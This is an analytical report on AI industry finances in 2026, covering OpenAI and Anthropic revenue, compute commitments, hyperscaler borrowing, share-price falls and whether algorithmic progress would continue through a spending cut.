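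OpenAI's growth then stopped, with annualized revenue still at about $50 billion at the end of November. Landymore reports that this was 20 percent below what the company had hoped for. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) uses a slightly different measure, putting the miss at nearly 20 percent of projected quarterly performance. Either way, it is a revenue shortfall in the strict sense. If the target was for the end of November, OpenAI had been planning for about $62 billion. That would have required 25 percent growth in two months, a rate that would almost quadruple revenue in a year. In the worked example's units, OpenAI had fallen about a third of a doubling behind its target.

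GPT-6.2 scored higher than its predecessor on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but people inside OpenAI told reporters that the launch had disappointed and that customers were not spending more. Better benchmark scores therefore do not guarantee higher sales within weeks.

Customers may have been slow to find uses for the new model, they may have given the extra work to Anthropic, or few of them may have been willing to pay for the improvement. Price cuts make all three explanations harder to assess because they can hide growth in use. Anthropic's documents, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), indicate that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off its third-quarter revenue. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47, so prices explain only a little of the company's slowdown.

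Two months is also too short a period to tell a temporary dip from a lasting slowdown in growth. OpenAI's second quarter looked weak too, but its third was its best yet.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use, with a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Customers who can increase their spending ninefold without signing a new contract can presumably cut it just as easily, so the revenue may not hold up in a downturn. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

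### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's commitments for compute and infrastructure come to about $895.4 billion. MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027, $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. 吕 reports that $213.8 billion of the total is under arrangements that carry termination rights or depend on conditions such as a partner raising the money for a data centre.

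Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion, which is close to the first year's bill for compute. After that, the commitments average about $116 billion a year to the end of 2030, so revenue has to reach about 1.7 times its third-quarter level just to cover them. If revenue grew 47 percent a quarter, it would reach that level in less than six months.

If growth stopped and revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate until the end of 2030, the company would take in about $288 billion, which is $159 billion less than its committed payments. Other costs, excluding pay in shares, would add about $77 billion to that gap if they also stayed at the third-quarter rate. The company would then need roughly $236 billion from elsewhere. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and Landymore reports that its share sale in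 November raised $81 billion, a small part of which went to existing shareholders. Together, these sources gave the company about $225 billion.

By this rough estimate, Anthropic could survive nearly four years without growth. It seems to have done what Amodei described and ordered compute for a future much less favourable than its own trend would bring. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, the company would need about $380 billion, far more than it has. The estimate leaves out interest and any compute Anthropic has not yet ordered. A company whose sales had been flat for years would also surely try to renegotiate its compute commitments.

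Caution also cost Anthropic money, as renting compute at short notice helped to cut its adjusted operating margin from 19 to 15 percent. That loss is small compared with bankruptcy, and a company can let a short-term contract lapse when sales disappoint. Nolan writes that Anthropic plans to replace this compute with cheaper capacity under long-term agreements, some of it in dedicated data centres. The change should raise profits in a good year, but Anthropic would owe more of its compute bill even if sales were poor. Tully found that about 70 percent of the combined value of seven large contracts was already impossible to cancel.

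OpenAI has less financial slack. It was losing more than $10 billion a quarter even before its revenue stalled, and it was trying to raise $20 billion from investors. If those losses were all cash, the $20 billion would cover them for less than six months.

### How much revenue would justify the spending

A company can waste its investors' money and still survive. To judge whether spending is worthwhile, analysts estimate how much revenue would repay it with a reasonable profit.

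The quickest way to estimate how much revenue AI investment requires is to use a ratio of capital expenditure to revenue. The consultancy Bain & Company estimated in 2025 that AI would need about $500 billion of capital expenditure a year by 2030. Cloud companies can sustain capital expenditure of around a quarter of revenue, so Bain concluded that this spending would require $2 trillion of annual revenue. The answer depends heavily on the ratio. The required revenue would fall to $1.25 trillion if AI companies could safely spend 40 percent of revenue on capital expenditure, and rise to $3.3 trillion if they could spend only 15 percent.

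It is also possible to build the figure up from costs. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80 percent of a data centre's cost. Suppose that companies spend $500 billion every year, that equipment lasts five years, that buildings last twenty, and that investors want a 10 percent return on money they have not yet got back. In the fifth year the costs are:

| Cost in year 5 | Amount |
|---|---|
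| Wear on equipment | $400 billion |
| Wear on buildings | $25 billion |
| Return to investors | About $145 billion |
| Total | About $570 billion |

This is a minimum, since it leaves out electricity, staff and AI developers' profits. Whether those add enough to reach $2 trillion is a matter of judgement. Bain's figure is best treated as an estimate near the upper end of a range that starts below $1 trillion.

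OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year. If they alone had to supply the whole $2 trillion by late 2030, their revenue would have to double every year, which is slower than either has grown over the past year. The growth required of them is lower because other companies also sell AI. But one year without growth would raise the requirement from doubling to about 2.6-fold a year for the remaining three years.

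Amodei thought the whole industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and that this was tripling annually, which gives around 100 gigawatts in 2028. At his estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, the compute built in 2028 alone would cost $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year. In the slowest case he found plausible, industry revenue is in the low hundreds of billions of dollars in 2028 and reaches the trillions by 2030. These figures are rough, and he worked some of them out as he spoke. Together they imply that if revenue grows that slowly, either the industry builds much less than it was on course to build, or outsiders cover most of the cost for a couple of years.

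If a gigawatt of compute costs at least $10 billion a year, as he estimates, OpenAI's early revenue of about $10 billion a year per gigawatt would barely have covered that cost, leaving nothing for staff.

### When suppliers fund their own customers

Only money from outside the AI industry can ultimately repay the investment, and adding up AI companies' sales overstates how much of that money there is. Some of the excess is ordinary double counting. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's model through a cloud marketplace, Anthropic records $100 in revenue. If the cloud company keeps a $20 fee, it records $20. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic then spends about $58 of the $100 on compute, which a cloud company also records as revenue. The three entries total about $178, but the customer paid only $100.

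Circular financing also distorts reported revenue. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which earns $6 billion from its customers and spends the entire $16 billion on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $16 billion in sales, which overstates customer demand by $10 billion. If the chipmaker stopped investing, its sales would fall by more than 60 percent, even if the developer's customers kept paying the same amount.

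Such deals can be legitimate. The chipmaker has paid real money for a share of the developer. If the developer's own revenue later grows to $16 billion, the investment will only have brought forward sales that would have happened anyway, much as a carmaker's loans to its buyers do. But as long as the funding continues, it can hide a shortfall in the developer's revenue while other companies order more machines based on the reported sales.

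Accounts give a rough idea of how exposed each developer's suppliers are to a loss of investor funding. In the third quarter of 2026, customers supplied about 48 cents of each dollar OpenAI spent, excluding pay in shares, and the rest had to come from investors or earlier savings. Revenue covered about 97 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's operating expenses. A cloud company that rents machines to Anthropic is therefore paid mostly with money from Anthropic's customers, though the accounts don't show where those customers got it.

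Anthropic's suppliers are also among its owners. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly strategic business partners. A software start-up that builds its product on Anthropic's models may be paying with venture capital. Anthropic's accounts count those payments as outside revenue, but they would end along with the start-up's funding if investors lost interest in AI.

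## How investors and lenders react to disappointing revenue

OpenAI relies on investors for about half of what it spends, so the damage from a revenue shortfall depends largely on how those investors react. In the worked example, θ stood for the strength of that reaction, which has two parts. Investors and lenders change the price at which they provide money, and companies then decide whether to change their spending. Share prices and bond yields show the first change within hours, but the second may not appear until companies publish new plans months later. Technology shares fell sharply several times in 2026, so the two changes can be compared.

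### From profits to borrowing

The hyperscalers relied less on profits and more on borrowing in 2026. According to Chicago Booth, they spent about $380 billion in 2025 and were on course to spend roughly twice as much in 2026. The ECB's November review found that free cash flow had turned negative at most American hyperscalers that year. The review also cites forecasts that the biggest American technology firms could spend about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026).

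金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's expected Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave to spend $800 billion in 2026. Their businesses produced $644 billion in cash after dividends in the twelve months to June. The periods don't quite match, but the difference of $156 billion suggests that the companies needed outside funding or savings to cover about a fifth of the spending. Moody's expects them to spend over $1 trillion in 2027, which would more than double the gap if their cash flow did not grow.

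Interest on existing debt is not yet a burden for the largest companies. The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI debt just hit $350bn* puts one year's combined interest for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $10 billion, while Google alone produced about $64 billion of cash in one quarter.

Most of what these five companies have promised to pay doesn't appear in their accounts as debt. Moody's counts about $770 billion of adjusted debt and a further $2.8 trillion of committed spending, including about $1 trillion for data centre leases that have not started. The ECB counts more than $4 trillion of commitments outside the balance sheet, but it uses a different method and a larger group of companies that includes Nvidia and Anthropic.

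According to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), such commitments arise when a hyperscaler agrees to rent a data centre for many years and the owner borrows against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules, the hyperscaler does not record the lease as a liability until the data centre goes into use. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, for example, belongs to a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took an 80 percent stake, so the full debt stays off Meta's balance sheet.

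The ECB warns that if earnings disappoint, this debt would gradually move onto the hyperscalers' balance sheets and weaken their credit ratings. The leases will appear there as the buildings open, even if earnings are strong. But with weak earnings, a company would have less profit to cover them, and its reported debt would rise just as lenders were scrutinizing it more closely.

### Why debt can make a shortfall worse

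Suppose the six companies' cash flow came in 10 percent lower, at $580 billion instead of $644 billion. If they borrowed nothing, they would have to cut their spending by 10 percent, but if they borrowed, the change in spending would depend on how lenders responded.

| What lenders do | New borrowing | Total spending | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the whole shortfall | $220 billion | $800 billion | None |
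| Lend as much as before | $156 billion | $736 billion | −8% |
| Lend half as much | $78 billion | $658 billion | −18% |
| Stop lending | None | $580 billion | −28% |

Patient lenders offset some of the shortfall, but to keep spending unchanged they would have to lend 41 percent more than planned to companies that had just disappointed them. Spending falls by a larger percentage than cash flow only if lenders cut new lending by more than 10 percent. When a company borrows to fund a larger share of its spending, that spending changes more if lenders increase or cut their lending.

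Lenders can also stop a project by charging more interest. A data centre that earns 12 percent a year on its cost is worth building with money borrowed at 7 percent, but not at 16 percent. In October 2026, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 passed 16 percent (Minevich, 2026, *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*). CoreWeave does not pay that rate on bonds it has already sold, but the yield indicates roughly what it would pay on the new loans it needs to keep expanding.

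Minevich also cites a nearly 63 percent chance that CoreWeave defaults within five years, or about 18 percent a year. Analysts usually calculate such figures from the price of insurance against default. Sellers of that insurance charge extra for taking the risk, so the true chance is probably lower.

### Four falls in share prices

In June, the chipmaker Broadcom reported very fast growth in AI sales but did not raise its longer-term forecast. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* cites this as one reason for that day's fall in technology shares. Customers were also beginning to question their AI bills. Uber had capped employees' use of AI after spending its annual budget for Claude Code, a programming tool, in four months.

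The July and October falls involved Alphabet, Google's parent company. In July its free cash flow was negative for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, and it raised its spending plan for the third time that year (Semafor, 2026, *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative*). In October its cash flow fell further, and its shares had their worst day on record (Ma, 2026, *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*). The November fall came in the week of Anthropic's share offering, the largest ever.

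| Episode | News | Share prices | Borrowing and fundraising | Spending plans and forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Broadcom does not raise its longer-term AI forecast | Nasdaq −4.2% and an index of chip shares −10.3% in a day | No comparable figure | In July, Alphabet raises its 2026 plan from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion |
| July | Alphabet's free cash flow turns negative and its spending plan rises | Alphabet −7% in a day | Alphabet has a $40 billion share offering pending | In October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan $720–740 billion for 2026 |
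| October | Investors doubt CoreWeave's finances, and Alphabet's cash flow worsens | Alphabet −12% in a day | CoreWeave's bond yield passes 16%, but Microsoft sells $25 billion of bonds | Microsoft says its spending will accelerate. In November, Nvidia raises its 2027 revenue forecast |
| November | Anthropic's shares fall after their debut, amid upheaval at Nvidia | Nasdaq −10% and Nvidia −23% in a week | Ten-year US government bonds yield nearly 5% | Forecasts only: Moody's expects over $1 trillion in 2027, while Bloomberg Intelligence cuts its forecast for specialist cloud firms by 40% |

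The Nasdaq is an American share index dominated by technology companies. Moody's figure covers the six companies above.

Alphabet and Meta do not appear to have cut their spending plans after the June fall. Alphabet raised the middle of its planned range by 8 percent, exceeding the $187.8 billion that analysts had expected, according to S&P Global (2026). By late October, Meta had raised the lower end of its range by $5 billion, as EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) reports.

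The July and October episodes are weaker evidence than they appear, because investors were reacting partly to the spending plans themselves. Investors sold Alphabet's shares after its July results even though its cloud business had grown by 82 percent, according to Fortune (2026). They objected to how much the company spent, not to a lack of customers. These episodes show that Alphabet would spend against its shareholders' wishes, but not what it would do if its cloud revenue fell short.

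A lower share price also costs a company like Alphabet little. After a 12 percent fall, it must sell about 14 percent more shares to raise the same $40 billion, but that sum is small for a company worth trillions. The same fall does far more harm to a smaller firm that pays for most of its expansion with new shares.

Spending plans for 2027 and 2028 are a better test than those for 2026, because companies had signed many of the 2026 contracts before the year began. Alphabet said in July that its 2027 spending would rise significantly, and Nvidia's higher revenue forecast suggests that its customers had not cancelled their orders. The hyperscalers reported their quarterly results before the November fall, so the evidence on its effects comes mostly from outside forecasters.

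Ma (2026) lists several earlier alarms in *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*, including the shock in early 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek raised doubts about whether AI needed so much spending. After each one, technology earnings kept growing and shares rose to new records. This suggests a low θ for small disappointments, but it doesn't rule out a threshold beyond which lenders react much more strongly. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, said in an interview that he did not know whether interest rates had reached the breaking point or could rise another quarter or half a percentage point first.

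### Interest rates, Nvidia and other causes

Nvidia's shares fell by 23 percent during a week in November when the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Reports that OpenAI's revenue had stalled came about two weeks later. A reported collapse in AI sales therefore did not cause the fall, so the fall is a poor measure of how investors respond to a revenue shortfall.

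Rising interest rates were one of several other causes. Oil prices and war in Iran had pushed bond yields to their highest levels in more than 20 years by October, and the US Federal Reserve was raising rates to bring down inflation. Higher rates reduce what investors will pay today for distant profits. A payment of $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 today at an interest rate of 4 percent and $61 at 5 percent, so its value falls by 9 percent even if AI revenue does not change.

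That could explain much of the slide over the autumn, but not the Nasdaq's 5.3 percent fall on 20 November. US government bond prices rose sharply that day, so yields fell. KSL's *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year* also reports gains for healthcare companies and makers of everyday consumer goods. Investors seem to have moved money from technology into safer assets.

Nvidia also had problems of its own. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) also cites a reported investigation into Nvidia's accounting by the American securities regulator, and political pressure to restrict chip exports. Nvidia's shares soared when its board reinstated Huang on 23 November, so part of their earlier fall probably had to do with him. But other companies' shares fell too. On 20 November,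 Anthropic's fell by 8.5 percent and CoreWeave's by 12 percent, to below their initial offering price. CoreWeave has close ties to Nvidia, so it's unclear how much of its fall came from the scandal and how much from doubts about AI.

Voters had also just backed limits on data centre construction. Such limits can reduce spending even if customers want more AI and lenders are willing to finance it.

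Borrowing costs can also rise when nobody doubts a company's revenue, because selling more bonds usually means offering a higher yield. Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, wrote on 6 November that hyperscalers' large bond sales had raised their borrowing costs in both dollars and euros. She added that euro area investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly.

June is the clearest case because Broadcom's news was about future AI revenue. Prices moved a lot, and the companies later raised their plans. But Broadcom's sales were still growing very fast and had only disappointed expectations, which is much milder than a year of flat revenue across the industry.

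### Where spending forecasts did fall

In early December, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of capital expenditure by specialist cloud firms such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale by about 40 percent. The forecast for 2027 to 2030 fell from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecasts for Microsoft by 11 percent and for Amazon by 2 percent. Tighter credit would produce this pattern, with the deepest cuts at the companies that depend most on borrowing. But Bloomberg Intelligence also blames permits and construction problems, so credit explains only part of the cuts.

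The 40 percent cut at the specialist firms is a smaller share of the whole industry's forecast spending. In October, Ma cited forecasts that five hyperscalers would spend about $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030. Adding the old forecast for the specialist firms brings the total to nearly $5.3 trillion over four years, and the $515 billion cut removes about a tenth of that. This estimate is rough because the two forecasts come from different sources. Hyperscalers might also take on some of the lost construction if customers who had planned to rent from a specialist firm rented from them instead.

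Some analysts already expected slower spending growth before the autumn falls. In July, the bank UBS forecast that hyperscalers' capital expenditure would grow by 25 percent in 2027 and just 6 percent in 2028 (Read, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). But in October, the research firm TrendForce raised its 2027 growth forecast for nine American and Chinese cloud companies from 50 to 60 percent (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). If spending does slow in 2028, it will be hard to attribute the slowdown to investors' reactions in late 2026 without evidence that companies cut plans they would otherwise have carried out.

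Private investment had also been shrinking. Minevich puts global AI funding at $239 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $153 billion in the second and $103 billion in the third. Yet OpenAI had its highest quarterly revenue in the third quarter. A few very large deals can dominate these totals, so three quarters don't establish a trend, but the fall is another sign that funding and revenue can move in opposite directions.

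### The argument that restraint prolongs the boom

Some investors welcome tighter credit. Ma reports that the market strategist Ed Yardeni thinks limits on capital, electricity and political support are healthy for the boom, because companies without unlimited money have to choose projects more carefully. Yardeni expects hyperscalers to keep spending because their finances are strong. Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at Treasury Partners, told Reuters that slower spending would lengthen the cycle and could leave hyperscalers with more cash.

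The argument makes sense if the main danger is overbuilding. In Roman and Bertolotti's model, booms and busts fade when investment responds less strongly to sales. Suppose demand for compute will double in two years but companies are on course to triple supply. If lenders refuse to finance the weakest projects and supply only doubles, the remaining data centres stay full and their owners can repay their loans. If supply triples, a third of the machines have no customers, and their owners cut prices to attract them.

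Tighter credit could also help by lowering interest rates. The research firm Oxford Economics argues that a slower buildout would reduce demand for chips and other equipment, ease inflation and take some pressure off long-term rates. The remaining AI companies could then borrow more cheaply, which would counteract the original shock and lower the loop gain. This would probably happen slowly, since central banks respond to inflation across the whole economy.

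The weak point is the assumption that lenders can tell good projects from bad ones. A nervous lender may prefer the borrower with the most cash, even if a smaller rival has better customers. Hyperscalers could then keep building bad projects while good ones elsewhere went unfunded.

### The argument that tighter credit starts a spiral

A spiral could begin when a cloud firm cannot renew its loans. It cancels chip orders, and its suppliers lose revenue. If it defaults, its lenders may sell its chips or rent them out cheaply, which lowers what other owners can charge. This makes other lenders' loans less secure, because chips are often the collateral, the property a lender can take if the borrower fails to pay. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes this kind of link between credit and asset prices in models of past crises as relevant to AI if companies borrow heavily and collateral values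 depend on prices continuing to rise.

A fall in chip prices can force an indebted firm to sell a large share of its chips. In an invented example, a cloud firm owns chips worth $10 billion and owes $7 billion. A covenant (a loan condition) limits its debt to 80 percent of the chips' value. If chip prices fall by 20 percent, the chips are worth $8 billion and the debt is 87.5 percent of that. To get back to 80 percent by selling chips and repaying debt, the firm has to sell $3 billion worth, more than a third of its chips, which leaves it with $5 billion of chips and $4 billion of debt. If other firms are selling too, prices fall further.

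Nvidia's support for its customers could limit the damage or spread it. Minevich reports that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio data centre campus for OpenAI, and has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032. Nvidia would have to pay when demand for compute was weak and it was selling fewer chips. It could bear the cost at its current size, since the whole lease guarantee is less than one quarter's revenue. But Croucher reports that Nvidia now intends to be "disciplined and selective" about such support, which lowers its own risk but makes it less likely to help the next firm that gets into trouble.

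One reason to doubt the spiral, according to the economist Torsten Slok (2026), is that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds supply much of the money for AI. Unlike bank depositors, they don't demand it back overnight, and research has found that insurers help to steady prices in downturns. A pension fund with obligations 20 years away is also well suited to owning a building that lasts that long.

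This makes a sudden run on existing loans less likely, but it does not guarantee new ones. Minevich cites a Morgan Stanley projection of almost $570 billion in new AI-related debt worldwide in 2026. Half-finished data centres would still run out of money if patient lenders kept all their existing loans but refused to make more. The chips in a 20-year building also wear out or become obsolete much sooner, so the owner has to raise money several times to replace them.

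AI spending could contract without a general financial crisis. A stress test described by Chicago Booth estimates that losses on AI financing could reach $140 billion, and that most of the first losses would fall outside regulated banks. Moody's thinks most large technology companies can take on more debt, and that risk is moving to the banks, private credit funds and others that lend to data centres. Those lenders could withdraw from AI after heavy losses even if the rest of the economy were barely affected.

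### What would separate restraint from a spiral

Under both arguments, orders are cancelled at first, so counting abandoned data centres cannot show which is right. The rental price of compute is more useful. If lenders are holding back construction while customers still want machines, rental prices should stay high or rise. If customers are leaving too, or bankrupt firms are selling off their machines, prices should fall along with orders.

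| After credit tightens | Restraint | Spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Rental price of compute | Steady or rising | Falling |
| Chips and sites from cancelled projects | Stronger companies take them over | They stay unsold or sell at a large discount |
| Hyperscalers' borrowing costs | Steady or falling as competition for loans eases | Rising along with those of weaker firms |
| Hyperscalers' new spending plans | Still rising, perhaps more slowly | Below their earlier plans |

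In mid-November, the evidence on chip rentals favoured restraint. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that analysts were cutting their spending forecasts while companies that rent out chips had customers lined up for years ahead. On 1 December, Moody's still expected that demand for AI compute would not weaken in 2027, and that shortages of chips and electricity would make construction slower and more expensive.

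High rental prices are less reassuring if the tenants pay with investors' money. OpenAI's demand for machines, for instance, could stay strong until a fundraising round failed. Short-term rental prices would probably fall first, because tenants with multi-year contracts keep paying the old rate until they renew, renegotiate or default.

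## Whether AI would keep improving through a spending cut

A spending cut is more likely to be temporary if AI models keep improving on a smaller budget. Whether they would depends largely on how developers find better methods. Researchers can come up with good ideas without a data centre, but they usually need one to test them.

### The argument that capability follows compute

In the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. They assume that the time horizon depends only on the effective compute used in training, and that methods become more efficient only through experiments. For the experiments they use the same kind of research rule as *GATE*, with experimental compute in place of research spending:

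Growth of efficiency = k × efficiency^(−φ) × (experimental compute)^λ

Because φ is positive, efficiency growth would keep slowing if experimental compute stayed flat. Efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing, and it then grows λ/φ times as fast as that compute.

If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, the two assumptions combine into one equation:

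Growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/φ) × growth of research compute

γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, which in this model means γ was steady too. Whitfill and colleagues expect γ to stay the same, so in their forecast the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's.

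They estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/φ at OpenAI. With these values, 1 percent more research compute eventually lengthens the time horizon by about 0.89 percent. Roughly half of that gain comes from larger training runs and half from better methods. In this model, a developer can get better methods only by buying compute.

The experimental check is limited. Whitfill and colleagues took two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use nearly the same methods but different amounts of training compute. If γ is constant, a plot of time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95 percent after correcting for the balance between model size and training data. The line still flattened somewhat for the largest models, and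 they don't consider the result decisive. Because the check holds methods fixed, it also can't test whether better methods require more experimental compute, which is the assumption that matters most in a spending cut.

The forecast delays are longest for the hardest milestones. Under OpenAI's spending forecast, systems that complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time arrive seven years later than on the old trend, while those that complete them 50 percent of the time arrive four years later. AI reaches the 80 percent milestone later, so more of the progress towards it happens after compute growth has slowed. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays would be longer, and systems that complete week-long tasks 50 percent of the time would arrive seven years late instead of two.

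The model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware. Its main equations do not include researchers, human or AI, so adding AI researchers would not change the forecast. Whitfill and colleagues accept that the forecast would no longer be accurate if such a process began. In an appendix, they add human researchers, whose numbers grow by 60 percent a year regardless of compute. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

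Capability growth has not been as steady as the model requires. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. Growth in the time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If a new method can speed up progress that much, the ratio between compute growth and capability growth may not be fixed.

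Newer data on the time horizon may not settle the question. *My picture of the present in AI* describes the test behind the 50 percent measure as mostly saturated, meaning the best models score too high for it to measure them reliably.

### The argument that better methods do most of the work

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Kaplan also gave figures that outsiders had only been able to guess. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A system of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, could perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

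The figure includes training after a model's first stage, according to a clarification relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov, who forecasts AI compute, replied there that the statement covers only most of the year's Claude models. The largest ones, such as Claude Fable, may have used more.

Kaplan's examples show how much a model can gain after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, 12 points more than GPT-4.5, despite having a worse pretraining result. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results.

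*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, places many benchmarks on one scale to compare models that were not tested on the same ones. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so by this estimate better methods supplied a little over half of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold a year from their own model, with a range of about twofold to 37-fold, so the two estimates are compatible.

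Some estimates are far higher because they measure how quickly later developers catch up. One objection to *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* is that its result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could match them with far less compute. Catching up would help in a downturn by making existing capability cheaper to provide, but it doesn't produce models with new capabilities.

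If methods kept improving sixfold a year, AI would still improve fairly quickly through a spending cut. Suppose research compute has been growing fourfold a year and spending then goes flat, so that compute grows only 1.4-fold a year as chips get cheaper. Effective compute would then grow 8.4-fold a year instead of 24-fold, which is still two thirds as many doublings. Under the rule of Whitfill and colleagues, progress would instead eventually fall to about a quarter of its old rate.

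### Better methods come out of the same budget

Kaplan's account of the past is consistent with compute driving all AI progress. The 10^26 operations went into training individual models and don't include the experiments through which Anthropic learned to train them so efficiently. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

We can't infer from Anthropic's record whether its algorithmic progress would continue through a long period of flat spending, because the company has never been through one. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Much of that compute serves customers, so the growth in spending doesn't measure growth in research.

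The table below shows roughly how much more efficient methods become under the experiment rule, with φ set to 1 for simplicity and λ to 0.95. Compute for experiments has been growing fourfold a year, and with flat spending it would grow 1.4-fold a year.

| Spending on experiments | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 3.7× | 3.7× | 3.7× | 52× |
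| Stops growing | 2.6× | 1.8× | 1.6× | 7.6× |
| Halves at once, then stays flat | 1.8× | 1.6× | 1.5× | 4.4× |

In the first flat year, researchers still find many improvements, because they have as much compute as before and the next ideas are not yet much harder to find. By the third year, progress has lost most of its earlier pace. A brief cut therefore does much less harm than a long one, and existing contracts could delay the harm further. Recovery also takes time. If spending resumed its earlier growth after one flat year, efficiency would improve 2.5-fold in the following year and 3.2-fold in the year after. With a larger φ and the same ratio of λ to φ, progress would both fade and recover faster.

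Researchers might make up for some of the missing compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, halving research compute while keeping every researcher would slow progress by 27 percent. However, the same revenue and investors pay for both salaries and compute. If a company halved both its labour and its research compute, progress would slow by half.

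AI does a growing share of that labour. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, tried to measure the effect from inside Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

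Tadepalli says METR credits AI with 80 percent of the acceleration. He objects that once AI had made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to buy them more compute to test their ideas. Doubling progress through labour alone would take 3.5 times as much labour, but doubling both labour and compute would have the same effect. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after allowing for the extra compute.

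When people do the research, a company can cut its compute and keep its staff. But AI systems run on compute, so if they did all the research, halving compute might halve both inputs in Tadepalli's formula. Better methods would offset some of that loss by letting the same machines run more AI researchers. If that effect were strong enough, progress could speed up on a fixed budget, a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues exclude.

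*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers limit capability research to 15 percent of their compute from January 2027. It roughly estimates that this would delay an intelligence explosion, a very rapid self-reinforcing improvement in AI, by a year. In the paper's example of a developer's accounts, capability research starts at 64 percent of compute. Tadepalli's formula implies that cutting this share to 15 percent, with labour unchanged, would roughly halve the pace of progress. Even a drastic cut in research compute might therefore leave AI improving quickly, as long as the researchers stayed.

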